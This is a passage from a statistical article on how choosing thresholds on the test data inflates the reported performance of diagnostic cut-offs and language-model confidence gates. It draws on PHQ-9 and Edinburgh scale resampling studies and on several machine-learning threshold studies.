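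Ordinary error bars do not account for this bias. In the same simulations, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals around the highest observed index contained the true value in only 67% to 86% of runs. At a true index of 0.2 with 50 cases per group, the highest observed index was too high by 40%, while the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, which assumes a form for the score distributions, was too high by only 4%. However, the method's assumption about how the two distributions were related was correct in that simulation.

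### Strict gates keep few answers

Selective accuracy can be noisier than one would expect from the size of the test set. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) puts the noise from a finite evaluation set on the order of √(log(1/δ)/n), where n is the size of the set and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. At low coverage, however, the noise depends on the number of answers kept. If a gate keeps 10% of 200 cases, the estimate is about as noisy as one from a test of 20 cases.

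Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and a useless gate keeps 20 of its answers. The number of right answers among them follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of 17 or more is

P(17) + P(18) + P(19) + P(20) = 7.2% + 2.8% + 0.7% + 0.1% ≈ 11%

This gate would therefore show a selective accuracy of 85% or more, an apparent gain of at least 15 points, on about one test set in nine. The chance of reaching 85% would fall to 2.4% if the gate kept 40 answers, and to less than one in a million if it kept 200.

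That is the risk at one fixed threshold, before any selection. Suppose the team can instead keep either the 20 or the 40 highest-scoring answers, whichever set has the higher accuracy. The two sets share 20 answers, and by the normal approximation the difference between their accuracies has a standard deviation of 7.2 points. On average, the higher accuracy exceeds the true value by 0.4 times that standard deviation, or 2.9 points. Choosing between 100 and 200 answers would add only 1.3 points.

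A long sweep usually includes both strict and lenient thresholds. Scores fluctuate most at the strict ones, so the highest score tends to come from a strict threshold even when strict thresholds are no better than the rest. This fluctuation often makes a plot of selective accuracy against coverage jagged at the low-coverage end, and a team that reports the highest point on the plot will often be reporting one from that end.

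Cascade accuracy is safer in this respect, because escalating very few cases barely changes the score.

Some researchers limit the search to avoid extreme thresholds. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Treatment-Biomarker Interaction Based on Probability Index*, look for the biomarker level that best separates patients who benefit from a treatment from those who do not. They search only between two limits, such as non-extreme percentiles of the biomarker, because a cut-off near either end would leave one group nearly empty. Similarly, requiring a minimum coverage rules out thresholds at which a gate would accept almost no examples.

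### How many settings, and how different

A bigger search gives luck more chances, but the bias also depends on how much the settings differ.

When K settings have equal true accuracy, each setting's score has a part that all of them share, because some test sets are easier than others, and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally and averages to zero. If, for any two settings, exactly one is right on a share d of the cases, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(d/n), so each setting's own part has a standard deviation of √(d/(2n)). The average bias is this second standard deviation multiplied by the average maximum of K independent standard normal values.

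The table applies this to 200 cases. In the last column, the settings' results are independent, so two settings that are each right 80% of the time disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases.

| Settings compared | Average maximum of standard normal values | Bias in points, 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 32% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
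| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

The first settings tried add most of the bias. Going from 2 to 20 settings raises the average maximum by 1.3, while going from 20 to 200 raises it by only 0.9.

A threshold sweep produces a bias well below these figures because each step changes the score by at most one case. In the useless-gate example, the models disagreed on 10% of cases and the team could divide the test set in 201 ways, but the bias was only 1.6 points. Choosing among four settings that disagree with one another on 10% of cases would produce the same bias, and choosing among two hundred such settings would produce a bias of 4.3 points.

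Wang and colleagues similarly treat their maximum over cut-offs as the highest point of a random curve whose neighbouring values are correlated. They warn that a team that tests its best cut-off as if it had been fixed in advance will declare far too many false effects. For a useless gate, the reflection principle implies that if a one-sided test wrongly declares a gain for "always escalate" on 5% of large test sets, a team that holds its best threshold to the same standard will wrongly declare a gain on about 10%.

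Top-k settings can differ much more. When a developer raises k from 5 to 10, the model receives a longer prompt for every question, and any of its answers may change. The overall score may still be similar, since the answers that improve may roughly cancel those that get worse. A new prompt template has the same effect. A new confidence score reorders the answers without changing them, so the gate keeps a different set even at the same coverage.

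Teams often search over several of these at once. Suppose a team tries 5 prompts, 4 values of k, 3 confidence scores and 10 thresholds on 200 cases, and none of the 600 combinations is truly better than another. The prompts and values of k alone give 20 pipelines. If each pair of pipelines disagrees on 20% of cases, the bias from choosing among them is 4.2 points. Adding scores and thresholds to the search cannot lower the bias, because adding results to a set never lowers its maximum.

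The bias also has an upper limit of about 6.9 points if no two of the 600 combinations disagree on more than 20% of cases. This is the bias for 600 settings when every pair disagrees on 20% of cases. The joint search therefore inflates the result by between 4.2 and 6.9 points, whereas a threshold sweep on one fixed pipeline might inflate it by one or two points. Readers can't tell which search took place if a paper reports only its final threshold.

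Real settings are rarely all equally good, which usually makes the bias smaller. A prompt that is 10 points worse than the others has almost no chance of scoring highest on 200 cases, so it adds almost nothing to the bias. The bias comes mainly from settings whose true scores are within a few points of the best, and a team that has already discarded its bad ideas will have many of these.

### Choosing the threshold that just meets a target

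A team may choose the threshold that is cheapest to run, or the one with the most coverage, among those that meet an accuracy floor on the test set. The pipeline's accuracy on new data can then be below the floor, even if the reported accuracy is only slightly above it.

Suppose a hospital requires 90% of the kept answers to be right, and a lax threshold keeps 100 answers with a true selective accuracy of 88%. The threshold still meets the requirement on 33% of test sets, and on those sets the measured accuracy averages 91.5%, which is 3.5 points too high. If the threshold kept 1,000 answers with the same true accuracy, it would meet the requirement on only about 3% of test sets.

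Searching over thresholds makes this worse. A team that wants the most coverage in effect checks the laxest thresholds first and stops at the first one that passes. Each threshold that truly falls short of the floor gets a chance to pass by luck, and if one does, the team never considers a stricter threshold that truly meets the floor. Users then receive more answers than they should, and a larger share of them are wrong.

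*When Self-Consistency Hurts* shows that a single answer can decide whether a gate meets its accuracy target. The target was 98% of the accuracy of always voting, and the paper's four gates retained between 98.1% and 98.8%. The rule tends to produce results just above the floor, since a gate well above it could usually have skipped more votes. For one of the models, always voting gave 68 right answers out of 400, so meeting the target required at least 67. Never voting gave 66, which missed the target by one answer.

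That study estimates the share of votes skipped much more precisely than the accuracy retained. The gates skipped between 45% and 99% of votes, with 95% intervals extending less than 5 points either way. For retained accuracy, the lower ends of the intervals were between 76% and 86%. They were this low because retained accuracy is measured relative to the accuracy of voting, which was right on only 15% to 36% of prompts. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* fixes each threshold before resampling the prompts, so the intervals reflect the noise at that threshold but not the luck involved in choosing it.

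### A ceiling that covers every threshold

The calculations so far depend on assumptions about the models, the scores or the curve. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality assumes only that the test cases are independent draws from one population. It limits how far a measured share can be from its true value at all thresholds at once, including whichever one the team chooses.

The inequality applies to a single share, such as the share of all cases on which the gate keeps a wrong answer. To see why, list the confidence score of every wrong answer, and enter each right answer as a number below every possible threshold. The share of kept wrong answers at threshold t is then the share of the list at or above t. For a list of n cases and any margin ε,

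P(largest gap between measured and true share, over all thresholds, exceeds ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). For n = 200 this is √(3.689 / 400) = 0.096, so on at least 95% of test sets with 200 cases, the measured share of kept wrong answers is within 9.6 percentage points of the true share at every threshold. With 2,000 cases the margin is 3.0 points, and a margin of 1 point requires about 18,400 cases.

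The 9.6-point margin is larger than the bias a team should expect. The margin has to hold on 95% of test sets, while selection optimism is an average. It also covers the largest gap anywhere on the curve, in either direction, but the chosen threshold may not be where the gap is largest, and only a gap in the favorable direction inflates the result. Finally, the inequality must hold for shares near 50%, which are the noisiest. In the clinical example, the gate kept 16 wrong answers out of 200, or 8%, at a threshold of 0.70, and a share of that size has a standard error of only 1.9 points.

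The ceiling is even looser for the measures that papers usually report. A cascade's gain is the share of cases that are escalated and that only the large model gets right, minus the share that are escalated and that only the small model gets right. Applying the inequality to each share gives a combined margin of 21 points for 200 cases, whereas the useless gate's average bias was 1.6 points. For the Youden index with 150 right and 50 wrong answers, the margin is 0.33, about six times the average excess of 0.053 in the simulation with that split.

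The ceiling is least useful for selective accuracy, which equals one minus the ratio of the share of answers that are both kept and wrong to coverage. At 10% coverage, an error of 9.6 points in that share becomes an error of 96 points in selective accuracy, which makes the ceiling useless. The 9.6-point margin also does not cover a search over prompts or values of k, since each of these produces a new list of scores. Covering 20 pipelines at once by splitting the permitted 5% failure probability equally among them raises the margin to 12.9 points.

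## Measured bias in diagnostic test studies

The examples so far mostly used invented gates and simulated scores, but researchers in diagnostic medicine have measured the same bias on real patients' results, because they had to choose thresholds decades before anyone gated a language model. Many medical tests return a number, such as the concentration of a protein in the blood or the total on a questionnaire, and clinicians need a cut-off for acting on it. To choose one for a new test, researchers need patients whose true condition they know. Establishing that condition can take a biopsy, a scan or a long interview, so such patients are scarce, and researchers often chose the cut-off and calculated sensitivity and specificity on the same people.

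The Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire that screens for depression during pregnancy and after birth, is a typical case. *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools* (Bhandari, Levis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the scale's original validation study suggested cut-offs of 10 or 13 based on 84 participants, 24 of whom had definite or probable major depression. Researchers still commonly use cut-offs in that range.

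### Early simulations

Linnet and Brandt showed in 1986 that a test looks better than it is when researchers evaluate it at a cut-off they have optimised on the same data. Ewald reached the same conclusion in 2006. In both studies, which used simulated test results, the bias was largest in small samples.

In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated diagnostic studies, varying the sample size, the share of people with the disease and the shape of the score distributions. In each study they chose the cut-off with the highest Youden index and compared the sensitivity and specificity at that cut-off with the true values. When the true values were both 84%, the estimates were about 90% in studies of 40 people and about 86% in studies of 200. These errors overstated the Youden index by roughly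 12 and 4 points, respectively. The shape of the distributions made little difference at a given sample size.

They also tried three remedies: assuming a particular distribution for the scores, smoothing the ROC curve before choosing the cut-off, and leaving out one patient at a time, so that no patient's data is used to choose the cut-off that classifies them. All three reduced the bias, but worked less well when their assumptions were wrong.

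### 44,503 participants as a population

In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) drew their samples from real patients rather than from assumed distributions, which may be unrealistic. The questionnaire, known as the PHQ-9, scores nine symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. They combined 100 studies in which participants had both filled in the questionnaire and had a diagnostic interview, giving them 44,503 people, 4,541 of them with major depression.

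The researchers treated these people as an entire population, so they could calculate the true sensitivity and specificity at every cut-off. The Youden index was highest at a cut-off of 8 or more, where sensitivity was 80.4% and specificity 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 participants and analysed each one as a small research team might. They picked the cut-off with the highest Youden index in that sample and recorded its sensitivity and specificity there. They did the same with samples of 200, 500 and 1,000.

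The table gives the average error in percentage points, measured against the population's values at a cut-off of 8. Each error in the Youden index is the sum of the errors in sensitivity and specificity.

| Participants per study | Sensitivity, chosen cut-off | Specificity, chosen cut-off | Youden index, chosen cut-off | Youden index, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | +7.0 | −0.7 |
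| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +4.6 | +0.1 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | +1.2 | −0.1 |

The last column is a control. With the cut-off fixed at 8, estimates from studies of 100 people were still very noisy, but the errors averaged out to almost zero. The bias appeared only when the cut-off came from the same sample.

In studies with 100 participants, the chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% were 8. In studies with 1,000 participants, they ranged from 5 to 11, and 33% were 8.

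The usual PHQ-9 cut-off is 10, and Levis and colleagues confirm that it performs best against semistructured interviews, which are more rigorous. The cut-off of 8 in this experiment is not clinical advice. They got it because they combined studies that used different kinds of interview and ignored sampling weights, to have a single population to draw from. When they repeated the experiment using only studies with one particular semistructured interview, the bias was similar.

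### Why the error falls on sensitivity

About 10% of the population had major depression, so a study of 100 people had about 10 depressed participants and 90 others. Classifying one depressed participant differently changed sensitivity by 10 points, and classifying one of the others differently changed specificity by 1.1 points. In a study of this size, with the cut-off fixed at 8, sensitivity typically varies by 12.6 points through chance and specificity by 4.0.

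Choosing the cut-off with the highest Youden index exploits chance variation in sensitivity, the noisier of the index's two components. Suppose a team with only 10 depressed participants lowers its cut-off from 9 to 8. The test now also flags everyone who scored exactly 8. If one of them is depressed and five are not, sensitivity rises by 10 points and specificity falls by 5.6, so the index goes up. If none of them is depressed, the index can't go up. Ties aside, the best cut-off in a sample is therefore a score that at least one depressed participant happened to get, which means the team stops just after sensitivity has jumped by 10 points or more.

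Specificity was close to correct on average because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled. It was 16 to 17 points below the population's value at a cut-off of 8 in studies that chose a cut-off of 5 or lower, and 9 to 11 points above that value in studies that chose 11 or higher. The errors in sensitivity ran the other way and did not cancel, so sensitivity was too high on average. This was true even in studies that chose exactly 8, which were disproportionately those in which depressed participants happened to score 8 or more.

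### From the measured excess to selection optimism

Levis and colleagues compared each study's result with the true population value at the population's best cut-off. In the earlier notation, they measured R(c) − T(b), whereas selection optimism is R(c) − T(c). A clinic that adopts a study's cut-off of 5 will get the true performance at 5, even if the population's best cut-off is 8.

No cut-off has a higher true Youden index than a cut-off of 8, so average selection optimism in the index is at least 7.0 points with 100 participants and at least 1.2 with 1,000. Average selection optimism is the sum of the excess in the table and average threshold regret. For a large sample and a smooth curve with a clear peak, average threshold regret is one third of the excess, which would put selection optimism at about 9 points with 100 participants and 1.6 with 1,000. These estimates are rough because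 samples of 100 people with whole-number scores are far from those conditions.

The same argument fails for sensitivity alone. A cut-off of 5 detects more depressed people than a cut-off of 8, so part of the 6.4-point error is a true difference between cut-offs rather than luck. The lower cut-off also reduces specificity, which the Youden index takes into account.

### The postnatal depression scale

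Bhandari and colleagues had earlier run almost the same experiment on the Edinburgh scale. They used data from 13,255 participants in 49 studies, and 12.3% of the participants had major depression. The best cut-off in this population was 11.

| Participants per study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index | Range of chosen cut-offs | Studies that chose 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.5 | −1.3 | +5.2 | 5–17 | 30% |
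| 200 | +4.2 | −1.1 | +3.1 | 6–16 | 35% |
| 500 | +1.8 | −1.0 | +0.8 | 6–14 | 53% |
| 1,000 | +1.4 | −1.0 | +0.4 | 8–13 | 71% |

The true Youden index at the best cut-off was 0.62 for both questionnaires, and the errors in sensitivity were similar, but the excess in the index was smaller for the Edinburgh scale and fell faster as sample size increased. With 1,000 participants, its best cut-off was selected in 71% of samples, compared with 33% for the PHQ-9, which suggests that its curve has a clearer peak. At that size, a loss of specificity offset most of the apparent gain in sensitivity. A slightly low cut-off would produce that pattern even without chance error, so a reader who saw only the sensitivity figure would overestimate the bias.

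An individual study can also underestimate the best achievable Youden index. In samples of 100 where the chosen cut-off was between 5 and 8, sensitivity was 16.0 points higher and specificity 19.6 points lower than the population values at a cut-off of 11. The Youden index in these samples was therefore 3.6 points below the population's best. It may still have overstated how well such low cut-offs would perform on new patients, because their true index is also below the population's best.

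### Cut-offs that differ from study to study

In the 100 real PHQ-9 studies, which had a median of 194 participants and 28 cases of depression, the best cut-off ranged from 3 to 18. Levis and colleagues argue that chance often explains an unusual cut-off better than the conclusion researchers often draw, which is that their group of patients needs its own. They base this on their resampled studies, which produced widely different cut-offs even though all of them came from one population.

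The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because the extremes of 1,000 samples will be further apart than those of 100 studies, and the real studies differed in size and in the interviews they used. But Levis and colleagues also cite several large meta-analyses that found no substantive differences in accuracy between kinds of participant. That finding makes it harder to defend a special cut-off based on one small study.

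A cut-off can be unstable even when the AUROC is stable. *PIVKA-II and hematological parameters in hepatocellular carcinoma and non-malignant chronic liver disease* (2026) evaluates a blood protein as a marker of liver cancer. Correcting for optimism lowered the protein's AUROC only from 0.754 to 0.753, but the 95% bootstrap interval for the cut-off with the highest Youden index ran from 59 to 716 units. The AUROC correction does not account for the optimism from choosing a cut-off.

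*Predicting red breast syndrome after ADM-assisted breast reconstruction* (2026), which combines several blood and tumour measurements into a risk score, has a similar gap. The researchers used resampling to estimate the optimism in the AUROC at −0.001, but they had chosen the score's cut-offs on the full dataset and did not repeat that step in the resampling. They acknowledge this and describe their reported sensitivity and specificity as optimistic.

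Some checks find no bias. In *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, researchers chose cut-offs for two mental health scales on three quarters of their data and tested them on the remaining quarter, where sensitivity and specificity were as likely to rise as to fall. The cut-offs were also nearly the same when chosen on all the data, so chance had little effect on the choice.

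### When reviewers pool the published results

A meta-analysis can average out the noise in individual studies, but not properly if each study reports only its favourable cut-offs. A conference abstract by Levis, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), compares the published results of 13 PHQ-9 studies with their complete data. Eleven studies reported results for the standard cut-off of 10, but only three to six did for any other cut-off. The pooled sensitivity from the published results was close to the full-data figure at 10, but differed from it by 5 to 15% at every other cut-off. Specificity stayed within 2% of the full-data figure.

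This happens because each study's best cut-off depends on how its depressed participants happened to score. If they scored low, a low cut-off such as 7 looks best, and the study reports results around it. Published results for 7 then come largely from studies whose depressed participants scored low, so the pooled sensitivity there is too low. Conversely, pooled sensitivity is too high at high cut-offs. According to *N terminal pro B type Natriuretic Peptides* (2015), which concerns a heart biomarker, pooling studies that each used their own best threshold is likely to overestimate how well the marker predicts outcomes.

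### Applying the results to language model gates

The same mechanism applies directly to confidence gates. A gate's confidence score corresponds to the questionnaire total, and right and wrong answers correspond to the two groups of patients. A team that sweeps thresholds on its test set and reports the highest Youden index follows the same procedure as the resampled studies.

For an accurate model, however, the scarce group is the wrong answers, so the bias will tend to inflate specificity instead of sensitivity. That is worse for a clinical gate, because the gate is there to catch errors.

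The number of cases in the smaller group is therefore a better guide to the risk than the size of the test set. Bentegeac and colleagues apparently chose GPT-4o's cut-off on their test questions. The model got about 280 of those questions wrong, nearly three times the number of depressed participants in the largest resampled PHQ-9 studies, where the excess was 1.2 points. The reported Youden index of 0.66 is therefore probably too high by no more than a point or two. With only 100 questions and about 11 wrong answers, the same procedure could easily have added seven points or more.

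The exact figures do not carry over to language model pipelines. PHQ-9 totals are whole numbers, so researchers have fewer than 30 cut-offs to choose from, whereas token probabilities can give almost every answer its own score. The figures also measure bias in the Youden index, which weights people with and without the condition equally regardless of group size, so the bias in cascade accuracy or selective accuracy may differ. The PHQ-9's nine questions stay the same while researchers look for a cut-off, so the figures do not include any bias from searching over prompts, values of k or confidence scores.

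Language model teams also lack two protections that clinical researchers have. First, a new PHQ-9 study can use the established cut-off of 10, but a stated-confidence threshold of 0.80 chosen for one model may mean something quite different for another. Second, each clinical study recruits its own patients, so its sampling error is largely independent of other studies' errors, and pooling results at a fixed cut-off averages these errors out. Teams that all test on the same 1,273 MedQA questions share whatever is unusual about those questions, so agreement between their papers is weaker evidence than the same agreement between clinical studies.

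## Measured bias in language model and machine learning studies

Some teams that chose thresholds on their test data later checked how much this inflated their results, usually with cross-validation. This method chooses the threshold on part of the data, scores it on the rest, and repeats the process until every case has been scored. The differences from the original results have mostly been tiny. How reassuring that is depends on the size of the study and on whether the check could have detected a bias.

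### Checks that found almost no bias

Burleigh's grading cascades are the best-documented case. Three expert annotators judged each of the 2,100 decisions, and their majority verdict counted as correct. Burleigh built one cascade from each of three model families, pairing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4-nano with GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The selection rule was to use the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. No Gemini threshold met this condition, so the rule selected the one with the highest kappa.

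Burleigh first chose these thresholds on all 2,100 decisions, then repeated the choice in five-fold cross-validation, selecting on 80% of the decisions and scoring on the other 20%.

| Family | Distinct confidence values | Decisions escalated | Large model's kappa | Cascade kappa, all data | Cascade kappa, cross-validated | Standard deviation across folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13 | 7% | 0.819 | 0.802 | 0.804 | 0.029 |
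| GPT | 36 | 47% | 0.770 | 0.763 | 0.764 | 0.048 |
| Gemini | 3 | 13% | 0.810 | 0.783 | 0.784 | 0.042 |

Selection optimism would make the cross-validated figures lower. They are slightly higher, by at most 0.002.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In the GPT and Gemini families, all five folds produced nearly the same threshold, so cross-validation scored almost the same threshold on five parts of the data and averaged the results. That average must be close to the threshold's score on the full dataset.

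A choice whose gain is pure luck can still pass such a check. Suppose two equally accurate models disagree on 20 of 200 cases, and the team considers only "never escalate" and "always escalate". If the large model is right on 13 of the 20, "always escalate" gains six cases, or 3 points. Five-fold cross-validation sets aside about four disagreements at a time, which is too few to overturn a lead of six. It therefore selects "always escalate" in every fold and reports the full 3 points, although the true gain is zero. Over many test sets, the cross-validated gain would average out to the true gain, because cross-validation reports losses when the two settings are nearly level. On a single test set, finding no difference between the original and cross-validated gains mainly shows that the folds led to the same choice.

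One better reason to believe that the bias was small here is the number of decisions. On 2,000 cases, the useless gate from the earlier example would show an average gain of 0.54 points of accuracy. Claude Opus beat Claude Haiku by 1.2 points of accuracy and 0.036 kappa, so 0.54 points would correspond to about 0.016 kappa. That is close to the tolerance of 0.02, but it assumes a threshold between every pair of neighbouring cases. Burleigh's models stated so few different values that chance could inflate the gain much less.

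Choosing the threshold on the test set could have inflated the Gemini cascade's reported gain only slightly. Its small model output only three confidence values, all near the top of the scale, so even the highest threshold in the sweep escalated only 13% of decisions. On those decisions, the large model reached a kappa of 0.51 and the small model 0.25. Given that difference, the highest threshold would probably have scored best on almost any sample.

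Because the selection rule stops at a floor, it also favours thresholds that cleared the floor by luck, and the Claude cascade's kappa was only 0.003 above its floor. The 95% interval for the difference from the large model ran from −0.039 to +0.005, so the true loss could be almost twice the tolerance. Burleigh points out this uncertainty and says that anyone deploying such a cascade should choose the threshold on separate data.

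The rule would have little meaning with fewer decisions. Each fold contained 420, and kappa varied between folds by more than the 0.02 difference the rule is meant to detect. A cascade's loss relative to its large model varies less because both are scored on the same decisions, but the published intervals suggest that its standard error on 420 decisions would still be between 0.014 and 0.025.

A second check comes from medical imaging, but it has far fewer informative cases. In *CARE-X*, Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) describe a vision-language model that reads chest X-rays and can give a probability for a finding. They tested it on 1,047 radiographs from a cardiac intensive care unit in India. For each of five rare conditions, they swept thresholds on these radiographs to balance sensitivity and specificity, then reported results on the same radiographs. They also ran three-fold cross-validation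 for four of the five conditions.

| Condition | Positive radiographs | Sensitivity, reported | Sensitivity, cross-validated | Specificity, reported | Specificity, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 54 | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.753 |
| Fracture | 37 | 0.620 | 0.622 | 0.640 | 0.634 |
| Mediastinal shift | 30 | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.860 | 0.855 |
| Pneumoperitoneum | 27 | 0.890 | 0.852 | 0.940 | 0.948 |

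The largest difference in sensitivity, 0.038, comes from a single radiograph. The model found 24 of the 27 cases of pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen) at the reported threshold and 23 in cross-validation. For the other three conditions, it found the same number of cases both times, and the differences come from rounding.

Ranjit and colleagues conclude that choosing thresholds on the test data had a negligible practical effect, but their figures are also compatible with a bias of the usual size. In the PHQ-9 experiments, samples with about 20 depressed participants overstated the Youden index by 4.6 points, and samples with about 50 overstated it by 2.2. A bias of 2 to 4 points would therefore be unsurprising in Ranjit and colleagues' study, which had 27 to 54 positive cases per condition. In cross-validation, the index fell by about 3 points for pneumoperitoneum and hardly changed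 for the other conditions. One positive radiograph changes sensitivity by 1.9 to 3.7 points, so four conditions are too few to tell whether the typical bias is zero or 3 points. All the chosen thresholds are multiples of 0.05, so the search may have been coarse, which would limit the bias.

For a condition this rare, sampling error is a larger concern than the bias from choosing the threshold on the test set. Detecting 24 of 27 cases gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 0.72 to 0.96, before accounting for that bias.

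### Too few cases to check

Ranjit and colleagues did not cross-validate the fifth condition, a misplaced tube or line. They explain that its 38 positive cases are too few to estimate a threshold in three folds, although three of the four conditions they did cross-validate had fewer.

The omission matters because they describe the model's advantage over two rival models as most pronounced for pneumoperitoneum and misplaced tubes. Pneumoperitoneum had the largest measured drop, and misplaced tubes had no measurement. The rivals answered in text and had no tuned threshold, so any optimism favours only their model. This hardly threatens the conclusion for pneumoperitoneum, since one of the rivals found none of the 27 cases, but the effect on the comparison for misplaced tubes is unknown.

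*When Self-Consistency Hurts* tested a gate that decides when a small model's single answer needs a vote over five samples. The study used 400 mathematics problems and two open models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each in a full-precision and a compressed version. For each, the researchers chose a threshold with a target of 98% of the accuracy of always voting, then scored it on the same problems without checking it on separate data. They also compared three kinds of gate and presented the best one for each model, which is a second selection on the same data.

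The researchers could not measure the resulting optimism, but the counts behind their percentages give some idea of how much luck could have contributed. With the full-precision Qwen model, always voting gave 120 right answers on the 400 problems and never voting gave 114. The target of retaining 98% of always-voting accuracy required 118. The chosen gate voted on 56 problems and, judging from its reported retention, got exactly 118 right, four more than never voting.

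An uninformative score could plausibly have done as well. Voting corrected the single answer on 36 problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 30. If the score were uninformative, problems would go to the vote in random order, and each would add a right answer, remove one or change nothing. The selection rule stops as soon as the net gain reaches four right answers, and the probability of reaching it within the first 56 problems would be about one in four.

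This gate may still be good, but the result is not strong evidence that it is. The same calculation gives much stronger evidence for the gate on the full-precision Gemma model, where voting corrected 40 answers and spoiled 15. That gate had to gain 23 right answers over never voting, and it did so by voting on 221 problems. A useless score would achieve this less than 2% of the time.

The calculation also casts some doubt on the share of votes skipped, which the researchers consider their better-supported result. They report 86% for the Qwen gate, with an interval from 82.5% to 89.3%. That interval doesn't account for how chance can raise the share when the rule picks, among the thresholds that pass, the one that skips the most votes.

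Holding out half of the problems would have left too few to settle the question. On 200 problems, always voting would give about 30 to 73 right answers, depending on the model. A single answer would then change retention by 1.4 to 3.4 points, and the target allows a loss of only 2 points.

### Gains that vanish on new data

Sunaryono measured directly how often an apparent gain disappears, using conventional models for tabular data rather than language models. Most trials started from a classifier with a threshold of 0.5. A program scored 173 alternatives, which were other thresholds and mixtures with other models, on up to 1,800 labelled rows. Under what Sunaryono calls the naive rule, the program accepted the best alternative if it scored even slightly better than the original. It then scored the accepted alternative on a locked set of up to 100,000 rows that had not been used to choose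 it. Sunaryono counted the alternative as a false improvement if it scored the same as or worse than the original on the locked set.

Across five collections of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were false improvements. Four of the collections together contain 76 real datasets and clinical tasks. The fifth is synthetic, and Sunaryono designed it to produce about as many false improvements as real data, so it adds no independent evidence about the rate.

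Small measured gains were false much more often than large ones. Of the updates that gained half a point or less, 38% to 64% were false improvements, compared with 0% to 4% of those that gained more than 2 points. None of the 726 updates that gained more than 5 points was a false improvement.

The average bias behind these failures was modest. On 11 datasets not used to develop the method, the measured gain exceeded the gain on the locked set by 0.34 points of weighted F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity. This is of the same order as the 0.54 points that the useless-gate formula gives for 2,000 cases. Even so, 19.1% of the accepted updates on these datasets were false improvements, because many gains were small. Of the 1,064 accepted updates, 459 gained a point or less, and 164 of those were false.

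Depending on the metric, the bias could almost disappear. Sunaryono ran the same 12 clinical tasks with five metrics. Two are versions of net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts a penalty for each false positive. The penalty is a quarter of a true positive at a threshold probability of 20%, and a ninth at 10%.

| Metric | False improvements among updates accepted on any gain |
|---|---|
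| Weighted F1 | 23.6% |
| Net benefit at 20% | 20.0% |
| Net benefit at 10% | 3.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.3% |
| F2, which favours sensitivity over precision | 0.0% |

Most of these outcomes are uncommon, so a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 misses many of the people who have them. Lowering the threshold produces a large real improvement on any metric that gives sensitivity enough weight, and the selection bias is small by comparison. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it ranks thresholds in the same order as the Youden index. A team that replaces a poor default threshold with one chosen by the Youden index is therefore likely to get a real gain in balanced accuracy, even if it overstates the size of that gain.

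In one of the 12 tasks, identifying survey respondents with kidney disease, 133 of 200 trials accepted an update under net benefit at a 20% threshold. None of the 133 updates improved on the original model when scored on 100,000 locked respondents. The trials redrew the training rows but shared the locked respondents, so the 133 failures are not independent. They still show that the same mistake can recur reliably when no available change is better.

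Only 18 of the 173 alternatives changed the threshold alone. Sunaryono's results for threshold-only searches come from stricter acceptance rules, under which each update is tested on rows not used to choose it. False improvements made up one of 586 accepted threshold changes with gradient-boosted trees and seven of 150 with a nearest-neighbour classifier. These figures don't measure how often a team would be wrong if it accepted any threshold that scored better.

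Sunaryono's experiments on larger searches are more directly relevant to thresholds. When the grid of thresholds and mixture weights was refined from 173 to 11,249 alternatives, the naive rule's rate of false improvements stayed between 12.6% and 28.2% across the collections. Adding new kinds of model did more harm. On the 11 new datasets, five more model families brought the search to 711 alternatives and raised the rate from 19.1% to 22.4%. This fits the earlier argument that closely related settings add few extra chances of a lucky result.

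In one language model competition, the scores held up on a separate test. Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations*, describe their entry to KDD Cup 2025, where systems answered questions about photographs. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and "I don't know" scored zero. Their gate used a model's internal activations to estimate whether its answer was right, and withheld the answer if the estimate was 0.65 or lower. They chose 0.65 because it scored best on the public test questions, which they also used to pick the 65 detectors that the gate averages.

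The gate raised the average score on the public single-turn questions from −0.528 to 0.036. The organisers then scored the entry on private questions, where it got 0.036 on one single-turn task and 0.034 on the other. It scored 0.094 on the public multi-turn conversations and 0.104 on the private ones.

Most of that improvement did not depend on the choice of threshold. The ungated model was wrong on 73.5% of the single-turn questions, so a system that always says "I don't know", which would score zero, would have achieved most of the same gain. The gate left 87% of questions unanswered and scored only 0.036 higher than such a system. That small margin could easily have been luck, but it held up, and the share of correct answers among those the gate let through fell only from 65% to 63%.

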